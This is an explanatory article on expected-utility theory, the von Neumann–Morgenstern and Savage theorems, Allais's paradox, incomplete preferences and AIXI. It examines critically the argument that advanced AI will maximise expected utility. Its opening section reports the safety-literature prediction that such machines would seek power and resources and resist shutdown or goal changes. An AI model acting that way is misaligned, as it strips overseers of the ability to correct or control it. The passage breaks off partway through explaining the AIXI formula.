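# Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory and AIXI as reasons to model AI agents as expected-utility maximisers

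## What it means to call an AI an expected-utility maximiser

Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It assigns a number to every possible result of a choice, weights each number by the probability of that result, and recommends the option with the highest average. Economists have long used it to describe how people choose, and philosophers have used it to work out how people ought to choose. Researchers who worry about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use it to predict how machines that nobody has built yet will behave.

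That prediction rests on two pieces of mathematics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences over gambles chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward across every environment a computer program could generate. It matters how far either result applies to real machines because, as Elliott Thornley observes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), writers who accept the prediction typically go on to suggest that such machines will acquire power and resources and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls expected-utility maximisation the standard assumption in the machine learning and AI safety literatures about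 what makes an agent good at pursuing its ends, but also a substantive assumption that could be false.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

*One-Off Decisions*, part of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a robot that delivers mail in an office building. In a simplified version of the example, the robot can either take a long route and certainly arrive late, or take a short cut past a staircase, which usually gets it there on time but sometimes makes it fall down the stairs.

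The three possible *outcomes* are arriving on time, arriving late, and falling. A *lottery* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Suppose the short cut is a lottery with a 0.9 chance of arriving on time and a 0.1 chance of falling. The long way is also a lottery, with probability 1 of arriving late.

An agent *weakly prefers* lottery A to lottery B if it ranks A at least as high as B. It *strictly prefers* A to B if it ranks A higher, and is *indifferent* between them if it ranks them equally. For a machine, these terms describe how it is disposed to choose and imply nothing about feelings.

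An agent can also rank neither lottery at least as high as the other. Thornley's essay explains how to tell this apart from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gains an eleventh. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. A lack of preference that persists after one option is slightly improved is called a *preferential gap*. Much of the later dispute depends on this distinction.

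A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The *expected utility* of a lottery L is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(L) = \sum_{o} p(o)\,u(o)$$

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o and u(o) its utility. Give "on time" a utility of 100, "late" 80 and "fallen" 0. The short cut then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, against 80 for the long way, so a maximiser takes the short cut. If someone spills coffee near the stairs and the chance of a fall rises to 0.3, the short cut is worth only 70 and the maximiser goes round. The two routes tie when the chance of a fall is exactly one in five.

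The 80 comes from the textbook's procedure, which sets the best outcome at 100 and the worst at 0, then finds the gamble between them that the agent considers exactly as good as the outcome in question. Here the robot is indifferent between certainly arriving late and a gamble with an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of a fall. The 80 therefore describes which risks the agent would accept. It need not measure pleasure or money, and the agent's preferences need not be selfish.

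This is also why the order of the utilities is not enough to settle a choice. If the utility of "late" rises from 80 to 95, the three outcomes keep their order, but the long way now beats the original short cut by 95 to 90. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with a similar example about an umbrella. We can freely change only the zero point and the size of the unit, because such changes never affect which option has the higher expected utility. For example, doubling all the original utilities and adding 7 gives expected utilities of 187 for the short cut and 167 for the long way, so the short cut is still better.

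### Three claims in one phrase

"This AI maximises expected utility" can mean at least three different things, and discussions often slide between them.

Calling an AI an expected-utility maximiser can be a claim about how it works internally. An *explicit maximiser* stores a utility function and computes which action has the highest expected utility. The textbook gives a short algorithm that does this for the robot, in a version of the problem where the robot may also wear protective pads. The algorithm multiplies utilities by probabilities for each combination of route and padding. It gets 83 for the short way with pads, 80.6 for the short way without, 79.2 for the long way without and 74.55 for the long way with, and returns the largest.

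A robot can be *representable as an expected-utility maximiser* without calculating expected utilities. Suppose its designers give it a single rule for choosing between two routes: take the short cut whenever the chance of a fall is below one in five. The robot stores no utilities and multiplies nothing, yet it always chooses the route that an explicit maximiser with suitable utilities would choose. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports only this kind of claim, because it concerns the pattern of an agent's preferences, whatever produces them.

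An agent's choices alone do not always determine its goal. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of the field for mathematicians, that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. For example, a robot that takes a longer route may assign a high probability to falling on the shorter one or a very low utility to damage, and an observer who knows neither number cannot tell which.

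On the last reading, calling a system a maximiser means that treating it as one helps an observer predict what it will do next. This is a case of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which is predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents trade honesty against confidentiality and getting the task done, defends its use of human-like terms on the grounds that a goal inferred from the first half of an agent's run makes the second half much easier to forecast. It makes no claim about mental states. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) goes further and treats a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts its behaviour. On that view, the system does not need an explicit internal representation to have the belief,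 though one would perhaps be enough. The same paper warns that the stance is harder to apply to chatbots than to people or animals, because chatbots' apparent beliefs change easily with context and because chatbots readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

An observer can still predict some choices of a system that only approximately maximises expected utility. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) models such a system with a margin, so that it reliably rules out the worse of two options only when the better one beats it by more than that margin. In the padded version of the delivery problem, a robot that has left its pads behind faces routes worth 80.6 and 79.2. If its margin is 5, an observer who knows all of its utilities still cannot predict which route it will take.

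None of the three readings guarantees the others. A machine might explicitly maximise a function that nobody knows, and then we could predict little from the label. Tarsney stresses that expected-utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. In the other direction, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that expected-utility theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real situations. But anyone who knows what a colleague wants can often guess what the colleague will do.

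Recent work on language models shows why it matters which reading is meant. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, describes these models as developing "emergent utility functions", which sounds like a finding about their internal workings. It tests the expected-utility property by comparing the utility a model assigns to a lottery with the probability-weighted average of the utilities it assigns to the lottery's outcomes. A close match is evidence that the model can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, but other evidence would be needed to show that it chooses by calculating expected utilities.

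### Policies, rewards and losses

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's next action, or the probabilities of its actions, based on everything it has observed and done. Engineers can write a policy by hand, as with the one-in-five rule. Today's leading AI systems are *learned systems*, whose behaviour comes from training. Most are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure changes a little at a time.

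In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and then receives a number, the *reward*. The training procedure changes the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar situations.

A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word or word-fragment that might come next. The first stage of its training involves no reward. It lowers the model's average *loss*, where the loss on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave that word a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Developers then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, to turn it into a chat assistant or an agent that browses the web and writes code.

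People confuse loss, reward and utility, probably because all three are numbers to be maximised or minimised. Loss measures how badly a model predicted a piece of training data, and reward scores what a system did. Training procedures use both, but a finished system can run without either. Utility describes the ranking of outcomes behind the system's own choices, if there is such a ranking.

Vladimir Mikulik's essay *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) illustrates the gap between utility and reward with an imaginary experiment. Developers train an agent on mazes and reward it for reaching the exit door, which is always red. Then they freeze its policy and move it to mazes with blue doors and red objects. The agent might still find the door, break down and walk into walls, or competently go to the red objects. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things could have earned identical rewards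 in training, so the reward does not show which one training produced. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) goes further and argues that reward is not a utility function at all. In Turner's account, rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, and those may have nothing to do with reward. Turner says much the same of loss.

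Mikulik describes two ways to find out what a trained system pursues: inferring its objectives from the outcomes its decisions systematically bring about, and looking inside it for the algorithm. Observing behaviour can show at most that a system can be represented as a maximiser, so showing that it is an explicit one requires studying its internals.

### The argument from consistent preferences

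The *coherence argument* starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. A *dominated strategy* is a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together form a dominated strategy. If a robot strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap around the circle. After three swaps, the robot has the item it started with and three fewer pennies.

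Thornley's essay sets the argument out in three lines. With the theorem as a separate step, it runs:

1. An agent whose preferences violate any of the VNM axioms is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the preferences of sufficiently advanced AI systems will satisfy the VNM axioms.
4. Any agent whose preferences satisfy the VNM axioms is representable as an expected-utility maximiser.
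5. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will be representable as expected-utility maximisers.

The *VNM axioms* are von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions on an agent's preferences: completeness (the agent can compare any two lotteries), transitivity (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), continuity (small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse its preferences) and independence (mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which one it prefers).

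Premise 1 needs a separate argument for each of the four axioms. Each argument has to show that the agent would suffer a loss and could not avoid it without changing its preferences.

Premise 2 is a forecast, so defending it requires identifying a process that removes dominated strategies from real machines. Levine suggests competition, which may over time select against agents that lose their resources through bad trades. The process would also have to operate in the particular situations where violating the axioms causes a loss. The forecast depends on how companies train software, unlike the conclusion philosophers usually draw from money pumps, which is that rational agents *ought* to satisfy the axioms.

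Premise 4 is the theorem, and it applies to a machine only if the machine has preferences over lotteries that are stable enough for the axioms to be true or false of them. Going beyond line 5 to predict what the machine will do also requires some information about which utility function represents its preferences.

### The argument from ideal intelligence

The other argument begins at the top of the scale of intelligence and works down. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* (2014) compares AIXI to an idealised chess computer that plays perfectly by thinking through every combination of moves. AIXI does the same for life in general: it considers the consequences of all its possible actions in all the ways the universe might be, with more weight on universes that a shorter program can describe. No physical computer could run it. Hutter, in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*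 (2012), describes it as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. The argument is:

1. An agent is more intelligent the better it does, on average, across a very wide range of environments.
2. AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible in that sense.
3. As AI systems become more capable, their behaviour will come to resemble AIXI's.
4. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.
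5. So, as AI systems become more capable, they will come to resemble expected-utility maximisers.

Premise 1 holds only if the definition captures the sort of capability that developers are working towards. Premise 2 requires a proof that averages over environments without assuming the answer. Many researchers work with something like these two premises. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, places "Universal AI" at the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence that also contains today's systems.

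The argument depends mostly on premise 3. AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation, believes a version of it, namely that reinforcement-learning agents which learn continually and plan over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. It says that this claim needs to be made more rigorous, and that it is unsure how closely the agents converge or by what path. A reader commenting on the announcement distinguished two claims. The first is that one can define, on paper, a sequence of agents that approaches AIXI. The second, which premise 3 also needs, is that the systems companies build with popular training methods form such a sequence.

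Premise 4 is true by definition, but line 5 replaces "reward" with "utility". This makes no difference for AIXI, because Hutter defined it to maximise reward, but for a learned system the two can differ, as in the maze. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the original AIXI models only agents that maximise an external reward signal, whereas leading AI systems get most of their initial training from next-word prediction. The paper extends AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions. With that extension, the argument no longer has to assume that machines pursue their reward, but, like the coherence argument, it does not show what they do pursue.

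## 1944–1962: The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the early 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern needed numerical payoffs for their theory of games. In many games a player does best by acting at random, because an opponent can exploit any predictable habit. To compare random plans, the theory averages their payoffs, weighted by probability. But many economists of the time held that preferences only rank outcomes. If we know only that a player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 describe the player no better than 100, 2 and 1. But under the first set an even chance of winning or losing is exactly as good as a draw, and under the second it is far better.

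Their book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), solved the problem by starting from preferences over lotteries, which carry more information than preferences over outcomes. Expected utility was already an old idea, and Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, dates its revival to this preference-based version, which became the dominant economic model of individual decision-making after Leonard Savage extended it. The first edition stated axioms, and the second, in 1947, added a proof that a utility function can describe any preferences that satisfy them. A result of this kind is called a *representation theorem*.

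### The four axioms

The notation p ≿ q means that the agent weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q, p ≻ q means that it strictly prefers p, and p ∼ q means that it is indifferent. The *mixture* αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. Li (2025) states the axioms in this modern notation in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, which presents a version of the theorem for the computer proof checker Lean.

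*Completeness* requires that for all p and q, either p ≿ q or q ≿ p. A delivery robot satisfies this if it can rank any two results of a trip, ties included. It violates the axiom if it ranks neither a scratched casing nor a crushed parcel at least as high as the other. If that remains true when the scratch is made slightly shorter, the robot has a preferential gap.

*Transitivity* requires that if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r. A robot that always prefers the faster route satisfies this. But suppose three routes take 10, 11 and 12 minutes, and the slower ones have smoother floors. A robot that prefers the smoother route when the times differ by one minute, and the faster route when they differ by two, violates transitivity. It prefers the 11-minute route to the 10-minute one and the 12-minute route to the 11-minute one, but it also prefers the 10-minute route to the 12-minute one.

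The *continuity* axiom requires that if p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r. Suppose a robot prefers arriving on time (p) to arriving late (q), and arriving late to falling down the stairs (r). It satisfies the axiom if it would accept some small chance of a fall to be on time, but not a very large one. It violates the axiom if it would rather be late than accept any chance of a fall, however small.

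Li's own statement of continuity is too strong because it also covers cases where the agent is indifferent between q and p or between q and r. If q is p itself and r is worse, the agent would have to prefer some mixture of p and r to p, which independence forbids. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can therefore satisfy both Li's version and independence. The version with strict preferences avoids the problem and is strong enough for the usual proof.

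*Independence* requires that, for all p, q and r, and any α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r. Suppose a delivery robot prefers the short cut to the long way, but must now pick its route before a coin toss decides whether it makes today's delivery or stays in the dock. Both plans include the same half chance of staying in the dock, so independence requires the robot to still prefer the short cut.

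### How independence got onto the list

Critics have attacked independence more than any other axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it explicitly, even in the 1953 third edition of their book, as Fishburn and Wakker report in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. The omission greatly confused economists, who could see that expected utility implied independence but could not find the assumption in the book.

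Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed independence implicitly, by applying probabilities to "utilities" rather than to single lotteries. In their system, each utility corresponds to a whole class of lotteries that the agent ranks equally. Mixing classes makes sense only if it does not matter which member of a class goes into the mixture. So if p ∼ p′, a mixture containing p must be exactly as good as the same mixture containing p′, which is a form of independence.

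The book compares this to adding masses, which works because swapping one object for another of equal mass leaves the combined mass unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker point out that experiments have established this for masses, whereas experiments on risky choice have produced evidence against the corresponding claim about preferences.

Norman Dalkey explained the hidden step in 1949, but few people noticed, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952. Jacob Marschak and John Nash had already published the first statements of the independence axiom, in separate papers in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*.

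An early argument for independence was that the possible results of a lottery cannot complement each other, because only one of them happens. In a bundle of goods, by contrast, the value of one item can depend on the others, as a left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made this point in passing. Paul Samuelson, who had hesitated over expected utility, came to find it convincing in 1950, during a correspondence in which Savage was defending the theory. Samuelson in turn persuaded Savage that the theory needed the full independence condition, not the weaker one Savage had earlier thought sufficient.

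### The proof

When there are finitely many outcomes, the proof compares each one with gambles between the best and the worst. Suppose a second delivery robot has the same three possible outcomes as the first (on time, late, fallen) but dislikes lateness more. Let G(α) be the gamble with probability α of arriving on time and 1 − α of falling.

Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, so there is a best and a worst outcome. If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it is also indifferent between all lotteries, and a utility of 0 for everything represents its preferences. Otherwise, the best outcome is strictly better than the worst, as in this example, where "on time" is better than "fallen".

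A higher chance of the best outcome is always better. G(0.7) and G(0.6) share a 0.6 chance of arriving on time and a 0.3 chance of a fall. They differ only in the remaining 0.1, which is a chance of arriving on time in G(0.7) and of a fall in G(0.6). Independence means that the shared part does not affect the preference, so G(0.7) ≻ G(0.6).

The next step is to find the gamble that is exactly as good as arriving late. As α rises from 0 to 1, G(α) goes from worse than late to better than late, and it switches only once because a higher chance of the best outcome is always better. By continuity, the gamble at the switch is exactly as good as arriving late. If it were strictly better, a gamble with a slightly smaller α would be better too, and the switch would have come earlier. The same reasoning shows that it cannot be strictly worse. Suppose this robot's switch comes at α = 0.6. Its utilities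 are then u(on time) = 1, u(late) = 0.6 and u(fallen) = 0.

Now take two lotteries that involve all three outcomes:

| | On time | Late | Fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| q | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The robot is indifferent between arriving late and G(0.6), so by independence we can replace one with the other inside a lottery without changing how good the lottery is. In p, the 0.3 chance of arriving late becomes a further 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 chance of arriving on time and 0.12 chance of a fall, so p is exactly as good as G(0.68). In q, the 0.7 chance of arriving late becomes a further 0.42 chance of arriving on time and 0.28 chance of a fall, so q is exactly as good as G(0.62).

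G(0.68) gives a larger chance of the best outcome than G(0.62), so the robot prefers it. By transitivity, the robot also prefers p to q, even though p carries twice the chance of a fall. The expected utility of p is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68, and that of q is 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.62. These match the chances in G(0.68) and G(0.62) because an outcome's utility was defined as a chance of the best outcome, so a lottery's expected utility is the total chance of the best outcome after every substitution.

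The argument works for any finite number of outcomes and gives

$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_{o} p(o)\,u(o) \ge \sum_{o} q(o)\,u(o)$$

The converse, that every agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms, is easier to prove. Any two numbers can be compared, and their order is transitive. Because expected utility is a weighted average, it changes smoothly with the probabilities, and a part that two lotteries share doesn't affect which has the higher expected utility. An agent that violates even one axiom therefore has no utility function whose expected value represents its preferences.

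The substitution step also assumes that a lottery is defined by its final probabilities. Li defines mixtures this way, so a gamble that takes two draws to resolve counts as the same lottery as a single draw with the same overall chances. An agent that enjoyed the suspense of a second draw would treat them differently, and the theorem would not apply to it unless the outcomes were described to include the suspense.

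### Why the scale is not quite unique

The choice of 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes was arbitrary. Suppose another function v represents the same robot. Call its value for the worst outcome b and its value for the best a + b, where a is positive. The robot is still indifferent between arriving late and G(0.6), so

$$v(\text{late}) = 0.6(a+b) + 0.4b = 0.6a + b$$

In every case, v = au + b, so only the zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

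Ratios between differences in utility are therefore meaningful. For this robot, the step from fallen to late is one and a half times the step from late to on time. We can't meaningfully say that one outcome is twice as good as another, because a different b would change the ratio. The theorem also doesn't allow us to compare utilities between agents, since each agent's scale has its own arbitrary a and b.

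### What goes in and what is left open

The theorem assumes that someone has listed the outcomes and decided how finely to describe them, that each lottery has known probabilities, and that the agent has preferences over every possible lottery, including those nobody will ever offer it. Given these, it reduces an infinite number of comparisons to a few numbers. Once we know how the robot ranks the three outcomes, a single number, 0.6, determines every choice it makes between lotteries over them. With ten ranked outcomes, eight numbers are needed.

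The theorem does not specify what the agent wants or how it arrives at its choices. It also does not explain why anyone would obey the axioms, so arguments for obeying them have to come from outside the theorem. Samuelson's point about mutually exclusive results gives a reflective person a reason to accept independence, and other writers argue that an agent who violates an axiom could be exploited through trades.

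### Savage's theorem: deriving the probabilities too

A robot approaching a staircase usually has no list of probabilities. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) removed the need for one. Savage replaced lotteries with *acts*, which are rules that assign an outcome to each *state*, a way the world might be. For example, taking the short cut might lead to a fall if the stairs are wet and to arriving on time if they are dry. Savage's theorem derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences over acts.

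The probabilities come from preferences between bets. Suppose a robot can choose between two bets: arriving on time if the stairs are wet and late if they are dry, or the reverse. If it prefers the first, it must in effect treat wet stairs as more likely than dry ones, because the prizes are the same. Comparing bets on wet stairs with bets on coin tosses gives a number. Three tosses can come out in eight equally likely ways. If the robot would rather bet on wet stairs than on any five of these outcomes, but would rather bet on any six of them than on wet stairs, then its probability for wet stairs lies between 5/8 and 6/8. More tosses narrow the range. One of Savage's axioms in effect requires that the states can be divided finely enough for this to work. The theorem then gives a single set of probabilities and a utility function that is again unique up to au + b.

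The *sure-thing principle* plays the same role in Savage's theory as independence does in von Neumann and Morgenstern's. In Savage's example, which Fishburn and Wakker retell, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would. He should therefore buy it even if he doesn't know who will win. More generally, if two acts have the same results in some states, those results should not affect the choice between them. Applied to lotteries with known probabilities, the principle amounts to independence. When the probabilities are unknown, further axioms are needed to derive expected utility from it.

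One of those further axioms bears on a difficulty from the previous section, that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. Savage's theory gives unique probabilities only because it assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose a robot is indifferent between betting on wet stairs and betting on dry ones for the same prize. Its probability for wet stairs is one half if the prize is worth the same to it either way, but one third if the prize is worth twice as much to it when the stairs are wet. We can't tell from its choices between bets which description is right.

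### Allais's choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. The amounts were in francs, but textbooks usually give them in dollars. The first choice is between these two lotteries:

- A: 1 million dollars for certain.
- B: a 0.89 chance of 1 million, a 0.10 chance of 5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing.

The second is between these:

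- C: a 0.11 chance of 1 million and a 0.89 chance of nothing.
- D: a 0.10 chance of 5 million and a 0.90 chance of nothing.

Many people choose A over B and D over C, but no utility function is consistent with both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0, the utility of 5 million is 100, and the utility of 1 million is x, then preferring A to B means that x > 0.89x + 10, or 0.11x > 10. Preferring D to C means that 10 > 0.11x.

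Savage had made the same two choices when Allais first presented the problem. On reflection Savage redrew it as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

The last column is the same for A and B, and the same for C and D. Without it, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Savage concluded that preferring D had been a mistake and switched to C.

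Others took the choices as evidence against the axiom. Fishburn and Wakker describe theories that keep only part of independence, for example by applying it only to lotteries the agent ranks equally. The inventors of these theories mostly meant them as better descriptions of how people behave, and fewer defend them as accounts of how people should choose.

A third response keeps the independence axiom but redefines the outcomes. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) includes in each outcome what the agent would have received from the option it turned down. Getting nothing when the other lottery would have paid a million is then a different outcome from getting nothing when the other lottery would also have paid nothing. The paper shows that Allais's choices no longer violate independence when outcomes are defined this way.

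For example, suppose the lotteries are drawn separately, 1 million is worth 95 points, and getting nothing is 10 points worse if the other lottery would have paid 1 million and 20 points worse if it would have paid 5 million. Then A scores 95 and B scores 94.45, while D scores 9.01 and C scores 8.67. A is therefore preferred to B and D to C, which is the pattern Allais found.

This example depends on the separate draws. If all four lotteries depend on the same 100 tickets, then ticket 1 leaves the person who chose D with the same regret as the person who chose B, and the last column again makes no difference to the choice. Someone who still picks A and D after studying Savage's table cannot explain those choices by this kind of regret. More generally, whether an agent violates independence depends on how we describe the outcomes, and whoever applies the theorem must choose that description.

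### Preferences with gaps

The mathematician and game theorist Robert Aumann questioned a different axiom, completeness. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), he called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought that all of them were inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but that completeness was also hard to accept as an ideal, because it is unclear why rationality should require a person to have a definite preference between every two lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had also had doubts about completeness. Whether machines will obey it became a central dispute in the 2020s.

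Without completeness, Aumann could still derive a utility function that gives p a higher expected utility than q whenever the agent prefers p to q. But the agent may have no preference between them even when p has the higher expected utility. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) withdrew one of the paper's further theorems as first stated and gave stronger assumptions under which it holds.

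A single number per outcome cannot record where the gaps are, but a set of utility functions can. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved this in 2004. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, restates their result. If preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a somewhat stronger form of continuity, and every lottery is at least as good as itself, then there is a set U of utility functions such that

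$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_{o} p(o)\,u(o) \ge \sum_{o} q(o)\,u(o) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } U$$

The agent is like a committee that acts only when unanimous. Each member has complete preferences and maximises expected utility, and the agent ranks p at least as high as q only if every member does.

A robot might have two utility functions. Both give 1 to arriving on time and 0 to a fall, but one gives 0.6 to arriving late and the other gives 0.8. The gamble G(α) has probability α of arriving on time and otherwise results in a fall. Both functions rank arriving late above G(0.5) and below G(0.9). They rank arriving late and G(0.7) in opposite orders, so the robot has no preference between those two, and raising the chance of arriving on time to 0.71 does not create one. The robot has a preferential gap between arriving late and G(α) for every α between 0.6 and 0.8.

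The example also shows why Aumann's single function loses information. Averaging the two functions gives arriving late a utility of 0.7. The average preserves every preference the robot has, but it also ranks G(0.75) above arriving late, a preference the robot doesn't have.

The set is unique only in a loose sense, much as a single utility function is unique only up to au + b. We could add a third function that gives 0.7 to arriving late without changing the preferences the set represents, because whenever the other two functions both rank one option above another, the third does too. Leonetti extends the result to infinitely many outcomes if they can be put in a numbered list, and proves that it can fail if they cannot.

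This kind of representation constrains behaviour less than the original theorem does. When the functions in U disagree, it does not determine what the agent will do. A robot in a corridor must still act, and it might pick at random, continue what it was doing or follow some further rule, all of which are consistent with U.

Without completeness, the other axioms may also be less plausible. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, argues that this may be true of independence. In Lederman's example, a consumer likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The consumer has no preference between keeping what they have and giving up two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what they have and giving up two apples for four oranges. A fair coin will decide which of these two trades they make. On average the consumer gains one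 apple and one orange, which they would certainly like. If the consumer's utility functions are all the weighted averages of apples and oranges, every one of them favours the coin toss.

But the consumer will end up with one trade or the other, not an average of the two, and they prefer neither to what they already have. Lederman turns this thought into an axiom, Negative Dominance, under which an agent that strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q must strictly prefer some possible outcome of p to some possible outcome of q. Every plausible theory satisfies this axiom when preferences are complete, but Lederman proves that, given some other plausible assumptions, it conflicts with independence when preferences have enough gaps of the apples-and-oranges kind.

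Someone who thinks only the average matters before the coin lands will keep independence and accept the toss. Lederman instead gives up independence and shows that a theory with Negative Dominance and a weaker form of independence is at least consistent.

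## 2000 onward: How AIXI is built and what it assumes

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes an agent's probabilities as given, and Savage's allows almost any probabilities, so specifying an ideal agent completely also requires choosing the probabilities it starts with. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) takes them from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. It defines AIXI by combining that theory with the standard method for planning a series of actions.

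### Actions, observations and rewards

In each cycle k, AIXI takes an action and then receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. For a delivery robot, the action might be a turn of the wheels, the observation a camera image, and the reward 1 when a parcel arrives on time and 0 otherwise. The *history* is the full record of actions and percepts so far. The agent's task is to collect as much total reward as it can over a lifetime of m cycles.

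Total reward matters because useful actions often bring no reward at first. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) gives the example of a chess program that receives a reward only when it wins a game. The program would play very badly if it considered only the reward from its next move, because very few moves win the game immediately.

A designer who knew the probability of every percept after every history and action could calculate the best policy. The calculation would be very long, but mathematicians had known how to set it up since the 1950s. A general-purpose agent, however, has to work in environments that its designer cannot describe in advance.

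### Solomonoff's universal prior

Solomonoff's idea was to treat every computer program as a possible explanation of the data, and to give shorter programs more weight. Imagine a general-purpose computer that reads its program one binary digit, or *bit*, at a time, and let coin tosses supply the bits. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular 10-bit program is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the computer, running a random program of this kind, prints something that begins with x:

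$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the computer, p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and U(p) = x* means that the output of p begins with x. The sum counts each program only up to the last bit the computer needs to print x. A string of a trillion zeros gets a fairly high probability because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of that length gets almost none.

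To find the probability of a possible next symbol, we divide the probability of the data plus that symbol by the probability of the data alone. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) give the example of the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k gives 10 as the next number. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58. Both remain possible under the universal prior, but the first gets more weight because its program is shorter.

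This method of prediction makes few errors when a short program generates the sequence. Suppose the program is 20 bits long. It alone contributes 2⁻²⁰ to the prior probability of every opening stretch of the sequence, so that probability never falls below 2⁻²⁰. This prior probability is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each bit in turn, so the predictor can give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, however long the sequence runs. Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sequences. If some program can compute the true probabilities, the predictor's probabilities converge to them.

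The prior depends on the choice of computer, or equivalently of programming language. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to every program, enough for a translator. That number can be large, and critics of AIXI have used this fact to construct examples of bad priors.

### The formula

AIXI needs programs that respond to actions, so each candidate environment is a program that takes in the agent's actions and prints percepts. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the whole agent in one line:

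$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right:

- q is a program that simulates an environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
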